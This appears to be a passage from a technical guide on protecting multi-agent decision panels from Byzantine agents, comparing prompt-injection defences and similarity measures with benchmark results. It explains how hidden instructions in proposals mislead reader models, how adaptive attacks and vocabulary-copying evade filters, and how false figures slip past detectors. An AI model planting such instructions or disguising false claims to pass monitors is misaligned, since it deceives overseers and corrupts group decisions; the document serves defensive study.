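With 100 pairs and r = 5%, P is 5.95%. A longer list shrinks the first term, and generating a new random marker for every reading would nearly eliminate it. Neither change lowers r, the chance that a model obeys an instruction that is still plainly inside the markers. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues therefore searched for markers that would lower it, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the best ones. Long markers made of ordinary keyboard symbols, with words labelling the beginning and end, worked best. Emoji markers never got r below 10%.

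They then ran 1,200 attack samples against an agent that summarises text. Attack success was 1.83% with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3. The claim of stopping over 98% of attacks therefore holds only for the first two models. The researchers had tuned the markers on variants of the 20 strongest attacks in the same collection, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often. The method adds only 0.06 milliseconds per request, so there is little reason to leave it out. A panel should draw the markers after all proposals are in, with a new pair for each reader.

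### Deleting instructions with a trained filter

A filter tries to remove hidden instructions before the reader model sees them. Most hidden instructions are imperative sentences, but so is a lot of harmless text, and a panel's proposals are an extreme case. For example, agent 2 is supposed to write recommendations like "Revert to the previous version", which is grammatically an order.

Wang, Chen and colleagues built a filter called DataFilter. A preliminary version, which took only the untrusted text as input, stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it did so by discarding anything that looked like an instruction. To avoid this, DataFilter also takes the trusted task as input.

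The researchers made the filter by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 19,000 harmless pairs of task and text. Each pair appears four times in the training set, once unchanged and once with each of three kinds of simulated injection. The model learns to remove the injection and to copy clean text unchanged. Most injections are at a random point in the middle of the text. The researchers also included some texts that end abruptly, because early versions of the filter tended to invent an ending after deleting something.

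On AgentDojo, the filter cut the success rate of the important-notice attack from 42.2% to 0.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate that the filter adds under 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. For structured data, their software filters each field separately and rebuilds the record, so a filter fits easily into the rollback schema. If code has already checked the other fields, only the rationale needs filtering.

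DataFilter does much worse against a determined attacker. When a strong language model kept rewriting the injection with knowledge of the defence, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with DataFilter and 100% without it. Some of the successful injections were written to look like a necessary step of the real task. In a panel, the equivalent would be an instruction that looks like part of the evaluation procedure.

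These benchmarks also provide little evidence about how the filter treats advice, so a team should first run it on a batch of honest proposals and count how many recommendations it deletes.

### Reading the same text several times

Liu and colleagues propose SecInfer, a defence that tries to select a good reading of a contaminated text rather than prevent every bad one.

1. Ask the reader model the same question about the same text several times (five by default). Each time, add a randomly chosen instruction on how to reason, such as to break the question down or interpret it slightly differently, and sample the response with some randomness.
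2. If the answer must come from a fixed list, use ordinary code to extract a label from each response. Discard responses without a valid label, then take the most common label, breaking ties at random.
3. If the answer is free text, turn each response into an embedding and group similar responses. From each group, keep the one nearest the centre.
4. For free text, show these representatives and the original task to a judge model, which picks the one that best performs the task or rejects them all.

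This defense reduced the success rate of an attack that combined several known tricks from between 54% and 87% to zero on all six tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across four models and seven attacks, the success rate with the defense never exceeded 2%. The defense takes about seven times the computation, 0.61 seconds per sample instead of 0.09, although running the five readings in parallel reduces the time to 0.22 seconds.

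Liu and colleagues designed six more attacks specifically against SecInfer, and none succeeded more than 6% of the time. But when the attacker could write the entire text, one of them reduced the model's accuracy on the real task to zero for five of the six tasks. A Byzantine agent always writes its entire proposal, so a panel should expect some readings to yield nothing useful.

Step 2 is the larger problem for a panel. SecInfer discards responses that don't belong to the task, and in the main tests the hidden instruction was for a different task, such as detecting spam when the real task was to sort news articles. Agent 10's hidden instruction is meant to make the reader answer "keep", which is on the list. If four of five readings come back as "keep" and one as "roll back", the code discards none of them and "keep" wins. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When the real and injected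 tasks were both to classify the sentiment of a text, SecInfer lowered attack success only from 90% to 79%. That figure is a better guide to a vote between fixed verdicts than the attack success rates of zero in the main results.

### Defences against attackers that adapt

Researchers often test a new defence against attacks that were written without it in mind. PIArena, a platform by Geng and colleagues, tests eight defences on the same 13 datasets and adds an attack that adapts to each defence. A small language model first rewrites the injection in ten styles. If all of these fail, it revises them, making the text subtler if the defence caught it and more forceful if the reader model ignored it. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

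The table gives averages with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, as the reader. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the system works when it isn't under attack. "Plain" is the injected instruction alone, and "combined" adds several known tricks to it.

| Defence | How it works | Task score | Plain attack | Combined attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 56% | 72% | 99% |
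| PISanitizer | removes text | 0.74 | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | removes text | 0.63 | 37% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | removes text | 0.74 | 50% | 58% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ | retrains the reader | 0.58 | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | detects and refuses | 0.55 | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | detects and refuses | 0.66 | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | detects and refuses | 0.72 | 27% | 22% | 79% |
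| Attention Tracker | detects and refuses | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker stops nearly every attack because it refuses nearly everything. Among the usable defences, SecAlign++ does best, but it lowers the task score by a fifth, and a team can apply it only to a model whose weights it has. DataFilter does far worse here than in its developers' own tests, even against the plain attack. PromptArmor's results vary just as much: it kept attack success to 2.5% or less in the DataFilter tests on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the detector, but made almost no difference in the SecInfer tests. Reported success rates seem to depend heavily on the model, the task and who ran the test, so a team can't assume they will hold for its own panel.

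Large commercial models were also vulnerable. On one question-answering dataset, the plain attack succeeded 83% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all three, and PIArena's published results do not cover them. The results also do not cover SecInfer or polymorphic prompts.

In the adaptive figures, an attack counts as successful if any of its many attempts works, and the attacker sees the response to each one. A panel can deny agent 10 some of that feedback by accepting only one proposal per agent, keeping the filter's decisions private and withholding the other agents' reactions until the vote is over. An attacker can still practise elsewhere, which is easier when the panel uses public models, and anyone can download DataFilter.

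### Limiting what a misled reader can change

None of these defences reliably prevents a model from obeying hidden instructions, so the stronger measures limit the consequences when it does. The experiments above all tested a single model or agent, so the reasons for using the next three arrangements in a panel come from how they work rather than from measured success rates.

Having evaluators read one proposal at a time limits how many scores a hidden instruction can distort. Suppose the eight honest agents also act as evaluators and score all ten proposals. If each evaluator reads the ten together, agent 10's instruction can distort all 80 scores, but if each proposal is read in a fresh session, it can distort only the eight scores that agent 10's own proposal receives. This takes 80 calls instead of eight, and the evaluators can no longer compare proposals side by side. The sessions also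 need separate memory, since Chu warns that a malicious document can alter an agent's stored memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

Agent 10 can still give itself eight perfect scores. Taking the median wouldn't help, because all eight scores can be wrong. A panel that adopts the highest-scoring proposal would adopt agent 10's, so no agent should be able to gain more than its one vote through the scores.

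Code can pass on **only validated fields** (the verdict, the numbers, the evidence identifiers and other entries from fixed lists) and withhold the rationale. Readers of agent 10's proposal then see "keep", a confidence value and a few identifiers, none of which can hold a sentence. This works only if no field accepts free text. If agents can describe the scope in their own words, agent 10 can write its instruction there, so they need to choose the scope from a list of regions.

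Limiting proposals to fixed fields again loses any reason that has no field, such as a warning that the previous version has a security hole. A team can recover some of this information by having a separate model read each rationale alone and return a single label, such as the verdict it supports. An injection could then falsify one label on one proposal but could not pass text beyond that model.

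The most similar defence with measured results is Tool Filter, in which an agent chooses the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, where it reduced the success rate of the important-notice attack from 42.2% to 6.9%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 68.0%, because some tasks need a tool that the agent did not choose at the start.

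Ordinary code that counts labels does not interpret the proposals' text, so instructions hidden there cannot change the count. Given the ten original proposals, it returns 6 to 4 in favour of rolling back, regardless of what agent 10 has written. It also needs the least computation of all the defences, so it is hard to justify asking a model to read ten proposals and say which verdict has the most support.

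The program counts votes correctly, but it can't stop a proposal from influencing agents before they vote. If agents 1 and 2 read agent 10's proposal and changed their minds before voting, the code would correctly report 4 to 6. The team should therefore collect and lock all verdicts before any agent sees another's proposal. If agents can revise their verdicts in a later round, the team can at least compare them with the locked ones to see which agents changed sides and which proposals they had read.

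A panel may still use a model to write up the decision from the rationales. Instructions hidden in the rationales could influence that model too, so the code should insert the verdict and the count and give the model no way to alter them. The model's explanation could still be corrupted.

### Orders and false reasons

Agent 10 hides an instruction to the reader in its proposal, while agent 9 gives the reader a false reason by claiming that errors rose to 14%. Both can lead to a bad recommendation, but a filter for instructions won't catch agent 9's false claim.

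Geng and colleagues tested this by planting false information, without any instructions, in the passages a model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defence and 78% of the time with DataFilter. PromptArmor and PIGuard made no real difference. SecAlign++ lowered the rate to 58% and DataSentinel to 44%, which is still far too high.

A filter for injections learns to recognise text that tries to direct the reader, so it can miss false claims. Suppose errors rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, but a proposal says they rose to 14%. The false sentence contains no instruction, is on topic and has the same form as the true one. Telling them apart requires the error log, which more training on the wording of attacks can't supply. A fact-checker, conversely, can miss injected instructions, because an order is neither true nor false.

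Attackers can also switch from orders to claims. If the panel deletes orders, agent 10 can claim that someone in authority has already decided to keep the release. Geng and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that a defence without the necessary context must then try to detect misinformation.

For the rollback panel, the necessary context is the evidence. Agent 9's proposal is a verdict-preserving attack, so counting votes doesn't expose it. A program can expose it by looking up the error rate in E1, which is 1.4%, and comparing it with the 14% in the proposal's error-rate slot. This check works only because the schema put the number in a slot. If agent 9 enters 1.4% there and writes 14% only in its rationale, the proposal passes the check and everyone who reads the rationale sees the false figure.

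## Comparing proposals by meaning

A rationale with a false figure might still stand out if the panel can measure how closely two texts agree. The same measurement would show whether the agents that recommend rolling back have compatible reasons or only chose the same label.

Two pairs of rollback proposals provide a quick test of the usual methods for comparing proposals. Agent 1 writes "Roll back: errors rose from 0.2% to 1.4%", and agent 2 reports the same facts in other words ("Revert to the previous version; failures are seven times higher"). Agent 9 repeats agent 1's sentence with 14% in place of 1.4%. A good method would match agent 1's proposal with agent 2's and separate it from agent 9's.

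| Instrument | Agents 1 and 2 (same facts) | Agents 1 and 9 (false figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the text | different | different |
| Word overlap, from 0 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Angular distance between embeddings | probably close | probably closer still |
| Entailment in both directions | holds one way only | fails both ways |
| Language model as judge | probably the same | different, if it compares the figures |

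The first two rows are calculations. The others are expectations based on how the instruments work, so a team should test its own models on similar pairs.

### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match is the most dependable of the five methods on restricted fields, but it is useless on whole texts because it treats all honest agents' proposals as different from one another.

Word overlap treats each text as a set of distinct words. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of words that two sets share divided by the number of words in either:

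J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Agents 1 and 9 each use eight distinct words, counting numbers as words. They share seven and use nine between them, so J = 7/9, or 0.78. Agents 1 and 2 share only the word "to" out of 17, which gives 0.06. Agent 6, which recommends keeping the release, shares only "from" with agent 1, but its sentence is shorter than agent 2's, so J is 1/15, or 0.07. By this measure, agent 1 is slightly closer to agent 6, which disagrees with it, than to agent 2, which agrees.

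Word overlap therefore accepts the false figure, because "14%" is one unfamiliar word among several familiar ones. Longer texts make this worse. If two rationales have 40 distinct words each and differ in a single number, their overlap is 39/41, or 0.95.

### Distance between embeddings

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding. If u and v are two embeddings scaled to length 1, the angular distance between them is

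d(u, v) = arccos(u · v)

The angle between two vectors is zero when they point the same way and π (about 3.14 radians) when they point in opposite directions. H-CSC treats two proposals as close if the angle between their vectors is at most 0.65 radians (37 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.80.

Encoder developers train their models to place paraphrases near one another, which helps with agents 1 and 2. The same training makes an encoder insensitive to small changes of wording, such as a moved decimal point, so agent 9 would almost certainly pass.

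### Entailment and semantic entropy

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. On a strict view, two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other. A program can test this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither.

This test should reject the false figure, since the error rate can't have risen to both 1.4% and 14%, but a given NLI model may not detect the difference in the decimal point. The test is also too strict for the honest pair. Agent 1's figures imply a sevenfold rise, but the reverse isn't true, because errors could have gone from 0.1% to 0.7%. A team could relax the rule to match two proposals if one entails the other and the reverse direction shows no contradiction.

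Two-way entailment is best known from semantic entropy, a method for detecting when a model is making things up. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, credit it to a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy in bits is

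H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

A high H means that the answers disagree in substance, however they are worded. Counting every rollback proposal as a separate meaning gives an H of 3.32 bits, while grouping the proposals by verdict, 6 to 4, gives 0.97 bits. The result therefore depends mostly on how the proposals are grouped.

Entropy also doesn't protect against attackers who side with the majority. The eight honest agents split 5 to 3, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. If both Byzantine agents backed "roll back", the split would be 7 to 3 and the entropy would drop to 0.88 bits, so the panel would look more certain.

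### A language model as judge

A judge that checks whether two proposals mean the same thing may detect that agents 1 and 9 give different figures, but it can't determine which is right. If the judge instead checks whether the error log supports a proposal, it can reject agent 9's figure without looking at any other proposal.

The judge is the most flexible of the five instruments, but also the most exposed to manipulation, because it is a reader model and so reads agent 10's hidden instruction. Its answers may also vary between runs, and ten proposals require 45 pairwise comparisons.

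### From pairs to groups

A panel usually needs groups of matching proposals, so it has to turn pairwise scores into groups. The natural first step is to pick a threshold θ and link any two proposals whose distance is at most θ. Three rules are then available:

- **Connected component:** a group contains everything that a chain of links can reach.
- **Ball:** some member of the group lies within θ of all the others.
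- **All pairs:** every member lies within a set distance of every other member.

Suppose that θ is 0.65 and three agents recommend rolling back for these reasons (the distances are illustrative):

1. P: "The new code is failing everywhere."
2. Q: "Errors are up, and one region is badly hit."
3. R: "A regional outage has left us exposed."

Q is 0.6 away from both P and R, and P and R are 1.2 apart. In P the cause is the code, and in R it is an outage, so they don't match. The connected-component rule still puts all three in one group because Q links to both. This is called chaining, and vague proposals like Q tend to cause it. The ball rule also accepts all three, with Q as the centre. Only the all-pairs rule separates P from R.

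The first two rules give different groups when a fourth proposal, S, is another 0.6 radians beyond R. The four proposals still form a connected component, with its ends 1.8 radians apart, but the ball rule leaves one out because no member is within 0.65 radians of all the others.

Two members of a ball are at most 2θ apart, because each is within θ of the centre. Two members of a connected component of k proposals can be up to (k − 1)θ apart, because the chain between them can have k − 1 links. The bounds are equal for three proposals. Telling the rules apart takes four points, not three as Xu and Ounis state, because the middle point of a three-point chain is always a valid centre.

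With θ = 0.65, a ball never spans more than 1.3 radians (74 degrees). A component of five can span 2.6 radians (149 degrees), and with six or more members the bound exceeds π, the largest possible angle, so it excludes nothing. The guarantee for a component therefore weakens as more agents join, whereas a measure of consensus should give a stronger guarantee for larger groups.

H-CSC's specification calls for a ball, but its software used connected components. Of the 73 groups it certified in one set of tests, five were not balls. The widest group measured 0.964 radians, so none exceeded the limit of 1.3. Xu and Ounis recommend correcting the software, which would hardly change their results.

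Chaining may help attackers more than those numbers suggest. In a pilot with 20 attacks that replaced the reasoning behind a verdict, seven were within 0.65 of the centre of the honest proposals, but 15 got into the certified group. Xu and Ounis attribute the difference to chaining through honest proposals. Chaining probably explains part of the difference, but a ball can be centred on any member, so some of the 15 might have passed the ball rule too.

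The choice of θ matters at least as much as the rule. On 20 calibration tasks, a stricter version of the protocol looked for a group of five among all ten proposals, whatever their verdicts. It reached a decision in 15% of rounds at θ = 0.45 radians, 65% at 0.55 and at least 95% at 0.65, which is about 11 degrees larger than 0.45.

Equivalence of meaning is transitive, so if P means the same as Q and Q the same as R, then P means the same as R. Two-way entailment is also transitive as long as the NLI model makes no mistakes. A program that groups by entailment should still check all pairs, since one wrong label can join two groups.

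### Attacks that keep the verdict

The best evidence on how these instruments perform comes from the H-CSC evaluation, which covers 50 climate claims with eight honest proposals each. GPT-4o-mini wrote all 400 honest proposals and the 200 attacks. Every attack preserved the verdict and cited only real evidence.

Half the attacks were scope shifts, which subtly widen or narrow a conclusion by changing its time span, a quantifier such as "most", or the strength of a causal claim. On the rollback panel, an attacker could write "errors rose in all regions" when the log shows a rise in only one. The other half were reasoning substitutions, which replace the argument with one that the evidence doesn't support. In half the attacks of each kind, the attacker also had instructions to imitate the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure, length and confidence.

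Agent 9's altered number does not fit either kind neatly. It is closest to a scope shift, but it changes less of the text than most scope shifts would.

Xu and Ounis gave every proposal a suspicion score from each of five instruments:

- The encoder score was the angular distance from the geometric median of the honest proposals, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The encoder was one that the researchers had trained to separate honest texts from poisoned ones.
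- The word-overlap score was 1 − J, where J compares a proposal's words with a "consensus vocabulary" of words that appear in more than half of the other proposals.
- The evidence score did the same with the identifiers of the cited evidence.
- The judge, GPT-4o, saw the claim, the evidence and one proposal, and rated how well the evidence supported it.
- An NLI model looked for contradictions between the evidence and each sentence of the rationale.

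The last two check a proposal against the evidence, so they don't test two-way entailment between proposals or a judge that compares two texts.

The table gives two measures for each instrument. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest proposal, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The percentage is the share of attacks caught when the threshold flags 5% of honest proposals.

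| Instrument | Scope shift | Scope shift, imitating | Reasoning substitution | Reasoning substitution, imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.631, 0% | 0.621, 2% | 0.744, 6% | 0.724, 8% |
| Word overlap | 0.900, 38% | 0.865, 40% | 0.982, 80% | 0.963, 68% |
| Evidence identifiers | 0.565, 0% | 0.569, 0% | 0.614, 0% | 0.552, 0% |
| GPT-4o judge (10 tasks) | 0.807, 30% | 0.775, 10% | 0.877, 40% | 0.859, 50% |
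| NLI model (10 tasks) | 0.654, 25% (both levels) | | 0.651, 5% (both levels) | |

Word overlap did best in every column, far ahead of the encoder. At the 5% setting, it caught 113 of the 200 attacks. The encoder caught eight, or 4%, so it flagged attacks slightly less often than honest proposals. The encoder did this poorly even with access to the median of the honest proposals, which a real panel couldn't compute because it doesn't know which proposals are honest.

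The judge and NLI rows are much less certain because they are based on 40 attacks from 10 tasks, so each percentage for the judge is a count out of ten. The judge still caught 13 of its 40 attacks, far more than it would have caught at the encoder's rate. The paper's limitations section describes all the results as coming from 10 tasks and 40 attacks, but that description seems to be left over from the pilot, as do a few numbers in the main text that don't match the results table.

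At the 5% setting, each honest agent has a 5% chance of being flagged, so with eight honest agents, at least one is flagged in about a third of rounds if the flags are independent. Word overlap also missed 61 of the 100 scope shifts, which are the attacks most like agent 9's.

GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to whether the missed attacks were harmful. It rated 32% of the pilot's attacks as clearly problematic (4 or below out of 10 for support by the evidence), compared with 2% of honest proposals, but rated 20% of the attacks as essentially clean. No person checked these ratings, and the same model appears in the table as a detector.

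### Why the encoder failed

The same encoder did well on an earlier test, with an AUROC of 0.995, when the poisoned texts argued for a different verdict. Xu and Ounis attribute the difference to encoders learning to preserve topic and stance. A verdict-preserving attack leaves both unchanged while altering a quantifier or a causal link. A set of words keeps every word, including the ones the attacker changed.

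They also point to a broader cause, which is that honest agents differ from one another more than attacks differ from them. Honest dispersion is how far honest proposals lie from their centre, and attack displacement is how far attacks lie from that centre. In the pilot, which had 80 honest proposals, honest dispersion had a median of 0.528 radians and a 90th percentile of 0.992. Median attack displacement ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 across the four sets of attacks.

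Keeping 90% of honest proposals would therefore require a threshold of about 0.99, which would also admit more than half of each set of attacks. H-CSC's threshold of 0.65 excludes many honest proposals and still admits a good share of the attacks. The 90th percentile is slightly lower on the full set of 50 tasks, at 0.94, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

The same problem arises in distributed machine learning, where several computers train one model and some may send corrupted updates. The 2019 paper *A Little Is Enough*, cited by Xu and Ounis, showed that a few colluding participants can defeat distance-based defences by keeping their changes within the normal variation among honest participants.

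The measurement may exaggerate the spread among honest proposals. It included all eight from each task, 80 in total, apparently even those that disagreed with the majority's verdict. The encoder's input began with the verdict, so dissenting proposals would tend to lie further from the others. The attacks all shared the majority's verdict. If proposals were compared only within one verdict group, as in H-CSC, the honest ones might be closer together than they were in this measurement.

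### Can any filter work on free text?

Xu and Ounis draw a much stronger conclusion from these distances. They claim that when honest agents write free-text rationales, "no admissibility filter of any kind can work there". They support this with the judge's scores, which show a similar overlap. On a scale of 0 to 10 for unsupported claims, the 95th percentile for honest proposals was 5, while the medians for attacks ranged from 3 to 5.5. One honest proposal cited no evidence.

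The paper's own table contradicts the claim that free-text proposals can't be filtered. A word-overlap filter caught 57% of the attacks while flagging 5% of honest proposals, though that is too weak to rely on alone. The distances show only that the angle from a centre can't separate attacks from honest proposals. Other scores computed from the same texts may separate them better, as word overlap did.

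Even the narrower claim in the paper's abstract, that no embedding-based filter is viable for free text, rests on a single encoder, whose training set drew on just 488 Wikipedia passages about science and technology. A different encoder might do better, although any encoder that places paraphrases together will have some of the same trouble. It is safer to use the output schema to reduce the spread among honest agents' answers, though in the experiment described earlier this had a large effect only when answers shrank to a few words.

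### How far to trust word overlap

An attacker can defeat word overlap by copying the honest agents' words and rearranging them. "The release caused the errors, not the outage" and "The outage caused the errors, not the release" contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1, but they would lead an engineering team to opposite decisions.

Xu and Ounis acknowledge this weakness but didn't test it. Their imitating attackers were told only in general terms to sound like the honest agents, which lowered the AUROC by 0.035 for scope shifts and 0.019 for reasoning substitutions. An attacker who knew that the panel used word overlap could evade detection much better. Keeping proposals sealed until all are in would stop agent 9 from copying the others directly, but agent 9 could still run the same public model on the same question and get a fair idea of their vocabulary.

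A second experiment by Xu and Ounis suggests that word overlap also relies on honest agents using similar wording. GPT-4o-mini produced 350 statements about what a group of agents had concluded. Of these, 150 were faithful, including 100 paraphrases written to share as few words as possible with the original, and 200 were corrupted by scope shifts or reasoning substitutions. The researchers compared each statement with a compact summary of the group's proposals. Summaries based on embeddings separated faithful from corrupted statements with an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.642 for summaries based on word sets. This reversed the earlier ranking of the two methods.

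Agents 1 and 2 are like those paraphrases. If the consensus vocabulary on the rollback panel happened to be the words of agent 1's sentence, agent 9, the attacker, would get a suspicion score of 0.22, and agent 2, which is honest, would get 0.94. The program would then flag agent 2 and let agent 9 pass.

In the main study, all the honest agents ran on the same model, with five different prompt styles, and presumably shared many phrases. A panel that mixes models from several suppliers may share fewer. Xu and Ounis tried four agent models but never mixed them in one panel.

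### Grouping with embeddings or with a language model

Other systems use both ways of grouping. Patel and colleagues have several models perform the same small task, cluster the outputs by their embeddings and choose the answer with the most votes. If each of n agents errs independently with probability p, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n/2 (rounded up) to n

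Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. For five agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 0.1%. It includes only the agents' mistakes, so it applies only if clustering is perfect. If the clustering step groups a wrong answer with the right ones, as an encoder might with 1.4% and 14%, extra agents don't help. Patel and colleagues aim for 3.4 errors per million, so the clustering would have to be at least that accurate.

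They also assume that there is no attacker, that errors are accidental, and that agents that go wrong rarely give the same wrong answer. They assume each task has one correct output that can be checked objectively, which makes outputs far easier to group than advice.

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do the grouping in its system for improving the prompts of cooperating agents. The model reads a batch of written criticisms of an agent's failures, sorts them by the correction they call for, decides how many groups there should be and summarises each group. This can group criticisms in ways that no single distance measure would, such as putting together two that use different words but call for the same fix.

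AgentGrad tests each revised prompt on the failures in the group and then on separate validation examples, and keeps the prompt only if performance improves on both. It therefore tends to discard revisions that result from a bad grouping. The rollback panel lacks this safeguard because it has no reference answers to test against. It would also have to show all ten proposals to one model in a single call, so agent 10's hidden instruction could change every group.

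The main results of both systems measure the whole design, so they don't show whether embeddings or a language model groups texts more accurately. A team can test this for its own panel with little effort by having people sort about a hundred real proposals and comparing each method's groups with theirs. The sample should include pairs that differ by one number, negation or region.

### Choosing an instrument for each decision

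Counting votes needs only exact match on the verdict field. Exact match also suits any quantity, date or region that has its own field, once code has converted the values to a common form. Exact match and word overlap give every copy of the program the same result, but embeddings may not. When Xu and Ounis recomputed their embeddings in a second software environment, individual values differed by up to 0.00000036. Differences this small are harmless for sorting, but they can matter if a proposal lies right at the threshold or if two copies must produce identical bytes.

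Word overlap is a reasonable way to pick out rationales for a closer look. The program should compare each rationale only with others that support the same verdict, or it will flag agents 6 to 8 for disagreeing. Given the rate of false alarms, a flag should lead to a check of the evidence and never to automatic exclusion.

Embeddings are useful for sorting reasons by topic, for example to show the engineers that three agents raised concerns about the same region, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether two reasons are compatible. Two-way entailment or a judge is better for that. Either method should compare one pair at a time, with groups formed by the all-pairs rule. To decide whether a reason is true, the judge also needs the evidence, and a person should check a sample of its decisions.

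A short program can catch agent 9's 14%, which none of the similarity scores is well suited to do. The program extracts every number from a rationale and looks for it in the agent's own slots and in the cited evidence. It flags agent 9's 14% because the agent's slot and the error log both contain 1.4%. The program will sometimes flag honest agents for figures they calculated themselves, such as a percentage increase, but code can recalculate the common ones. The check cannot detect a false claim that contains no number.

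## Turning many proposals into one recommendation

After the rollback panel parses, checks and compares its ten proposals, the engineers still need one recommendation to act on. The panel can pick an existing proposal, have evaluators score all ten and take the highest-scoring one, or write a new text that draws on several.

| Route | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most typical proposal | questions that many agents answer correctly on their own | the majority is wrong, or the typical text contains a false detail |
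| Score proposals and take the best | proposals of very uneven quality | the evaluators share a bias or obey an attacker |
| Write a new text | questions where each proposal holds part of the answer | one agent's false claim ends up looking like everyone's view |

For the rollback panel, code has already counted the votes and set the verdict at 6 to 4, so the route affects only the reasons given for it. If the task were to draft a plan, there would be no votes to count, and the route would determine the whole plan.

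### Picking the most typical proposal

If the panel has sorted its proposals into groups by meaning, it can take the largest group and output one member. The usual choice is the member most similar to the rest. For a group of k proposals, code computes each one's average similarity to the others,

s(i) = (1/(k − 1)) × Σ sim(i, j), summed over all j other than i

and picks the highest. The result is always a text that some agent actually wrote, so the engineers can trace it to its author.

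A typical text can still be false. Agents 1, 2 and 9 all recommend rolling back. When similarity is measured by word overlap, agents 1 and 9 score 0.78 with each other, and each scores 0.06 with agent 2. Total similarity to the other two texts is therefore 0.84 for agents 1 and 9, and 0.12 for agent 2. Agents 1 and 9 tie for most typical, although one of their sentences is true and the other is false, and agent 2's honest paraphrase ranks last.

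Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced the similarity formula with a language model. They put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. With eight responses per question, the method's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary vote counting on two mathematics benchmarks, for both PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5-turbo, and it didn't require extracting the answers. It also improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where votes can't be counted. There it raised the share of PaLM 2-L's answers rated truthful from 62.9% for a random pick to 67.7%.

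Shuffling the responses made little difference, but adding more did not always help. Accuracy on one of the mathematics benchmarks fell when the number of responses rose from 8 to 16, which Chen and colleagues attributed to long prompts and the model's imperfect counting. All the responses came from one model, and none came from an attacker. On the rollback panel, the selecting model would also read agent 10's hidden instruction.

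Selecting for consistency also fails when the right answer is in the minority. In *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked at programming problems for which GPT-3.5-turbo had written one correct program and four wrong ones. Universal Self-Consistency and selection by word overlap each picked the correct program 13.9% of the time, while a random pick would be correct 20% of the time.

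The method is still in use in 2026, partly to train models without labelled data. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of several baselines for training Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's feelings and intentions. Rewarding the most consistent answer raised scores on two benchmarks by 1.5 and 2.0 points but lowered them on two others by 3.3 and 3.4. The researchers warn that rewarding consensus may favour answers that agree with each other over answers that the evidence supports.

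The paper's method first merges answers with the same meaning, so repeating an answer does not raise its score. For each pair of different answers, a model then writes tests, each describing an observation that would favour one over the other. A validator checks each observation against the input. An answer's score is the share of its supporting tests that pass minus the share of opposing tests that pass. The method improved results on all four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 30.7 points.

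A panel could use this idea without any training. A yes to "Did errors rise in every region?" would favour rolling back over keeping the release, and the engineers can check the answer in E2. Two colluding agents would gain nothing by submitting the same sentence. But Ong and colleagues did not include attackers either, and the model that writes the tests would have to read the proposals.

### The median of embeddings has no text

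H-CSC combines proposals by taking the geometric median of their embeddings. The result is a vector that usually matches no agent's proposal exactly, and H-CSC has no way to turn it back into text. The protocol can publish a verdict and this vector, and an auditor can later measure how close a statement is to the vector, but the engineers can't read it. To give them a sentence, the panel would have to pick the proposal nearest to the median, which again means picking the most typical one.

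Before taking the median, H-CSC discards proposals that lie too far from the others with the same verdict. Xu and colleagues found that this moved the result farther from the honest agents' centre instead of closer to it. The filtered median was 5.32° from that centre, while the median of all proposals with the winning verdict was 4.27° away. When attackers could read the honest proposals before writing their own, the distances were 5.48° and 4.32°.

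Xu and colleagues explain that the filter threw away honest proposals, and that the harm from this outweighed the benefit of removing Byzantine ones. The filter kept about 65% of honest proposals, compared with 73% for the whole verdict group. It also had few Byzantine proposals to remove in this test, because most attackers voted against the honest plurality and so were never in the winning group. Of the 100 attackers that read the honest proposals first, none voted with the plurality. The filter would have something to remove against attackers like agent 9, but the encoder's poor record on such attacks gives little reason to expect it to work well.

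### One false score and the geometric median

Scoring needs a way to combine the evaluators' numbers. Suppose five evaluators rate agent 1's proposal out of 100, and a Byzantine evaluator gives it zero:

80, 82, 78, 81, 0

Agent 1's proposal has a mean score of 64.2, which is lower than any honest evaluator's score, and a median of 80. A proposal that every evaluator scored at 70 would beat it on the mean but lose to it on the median.

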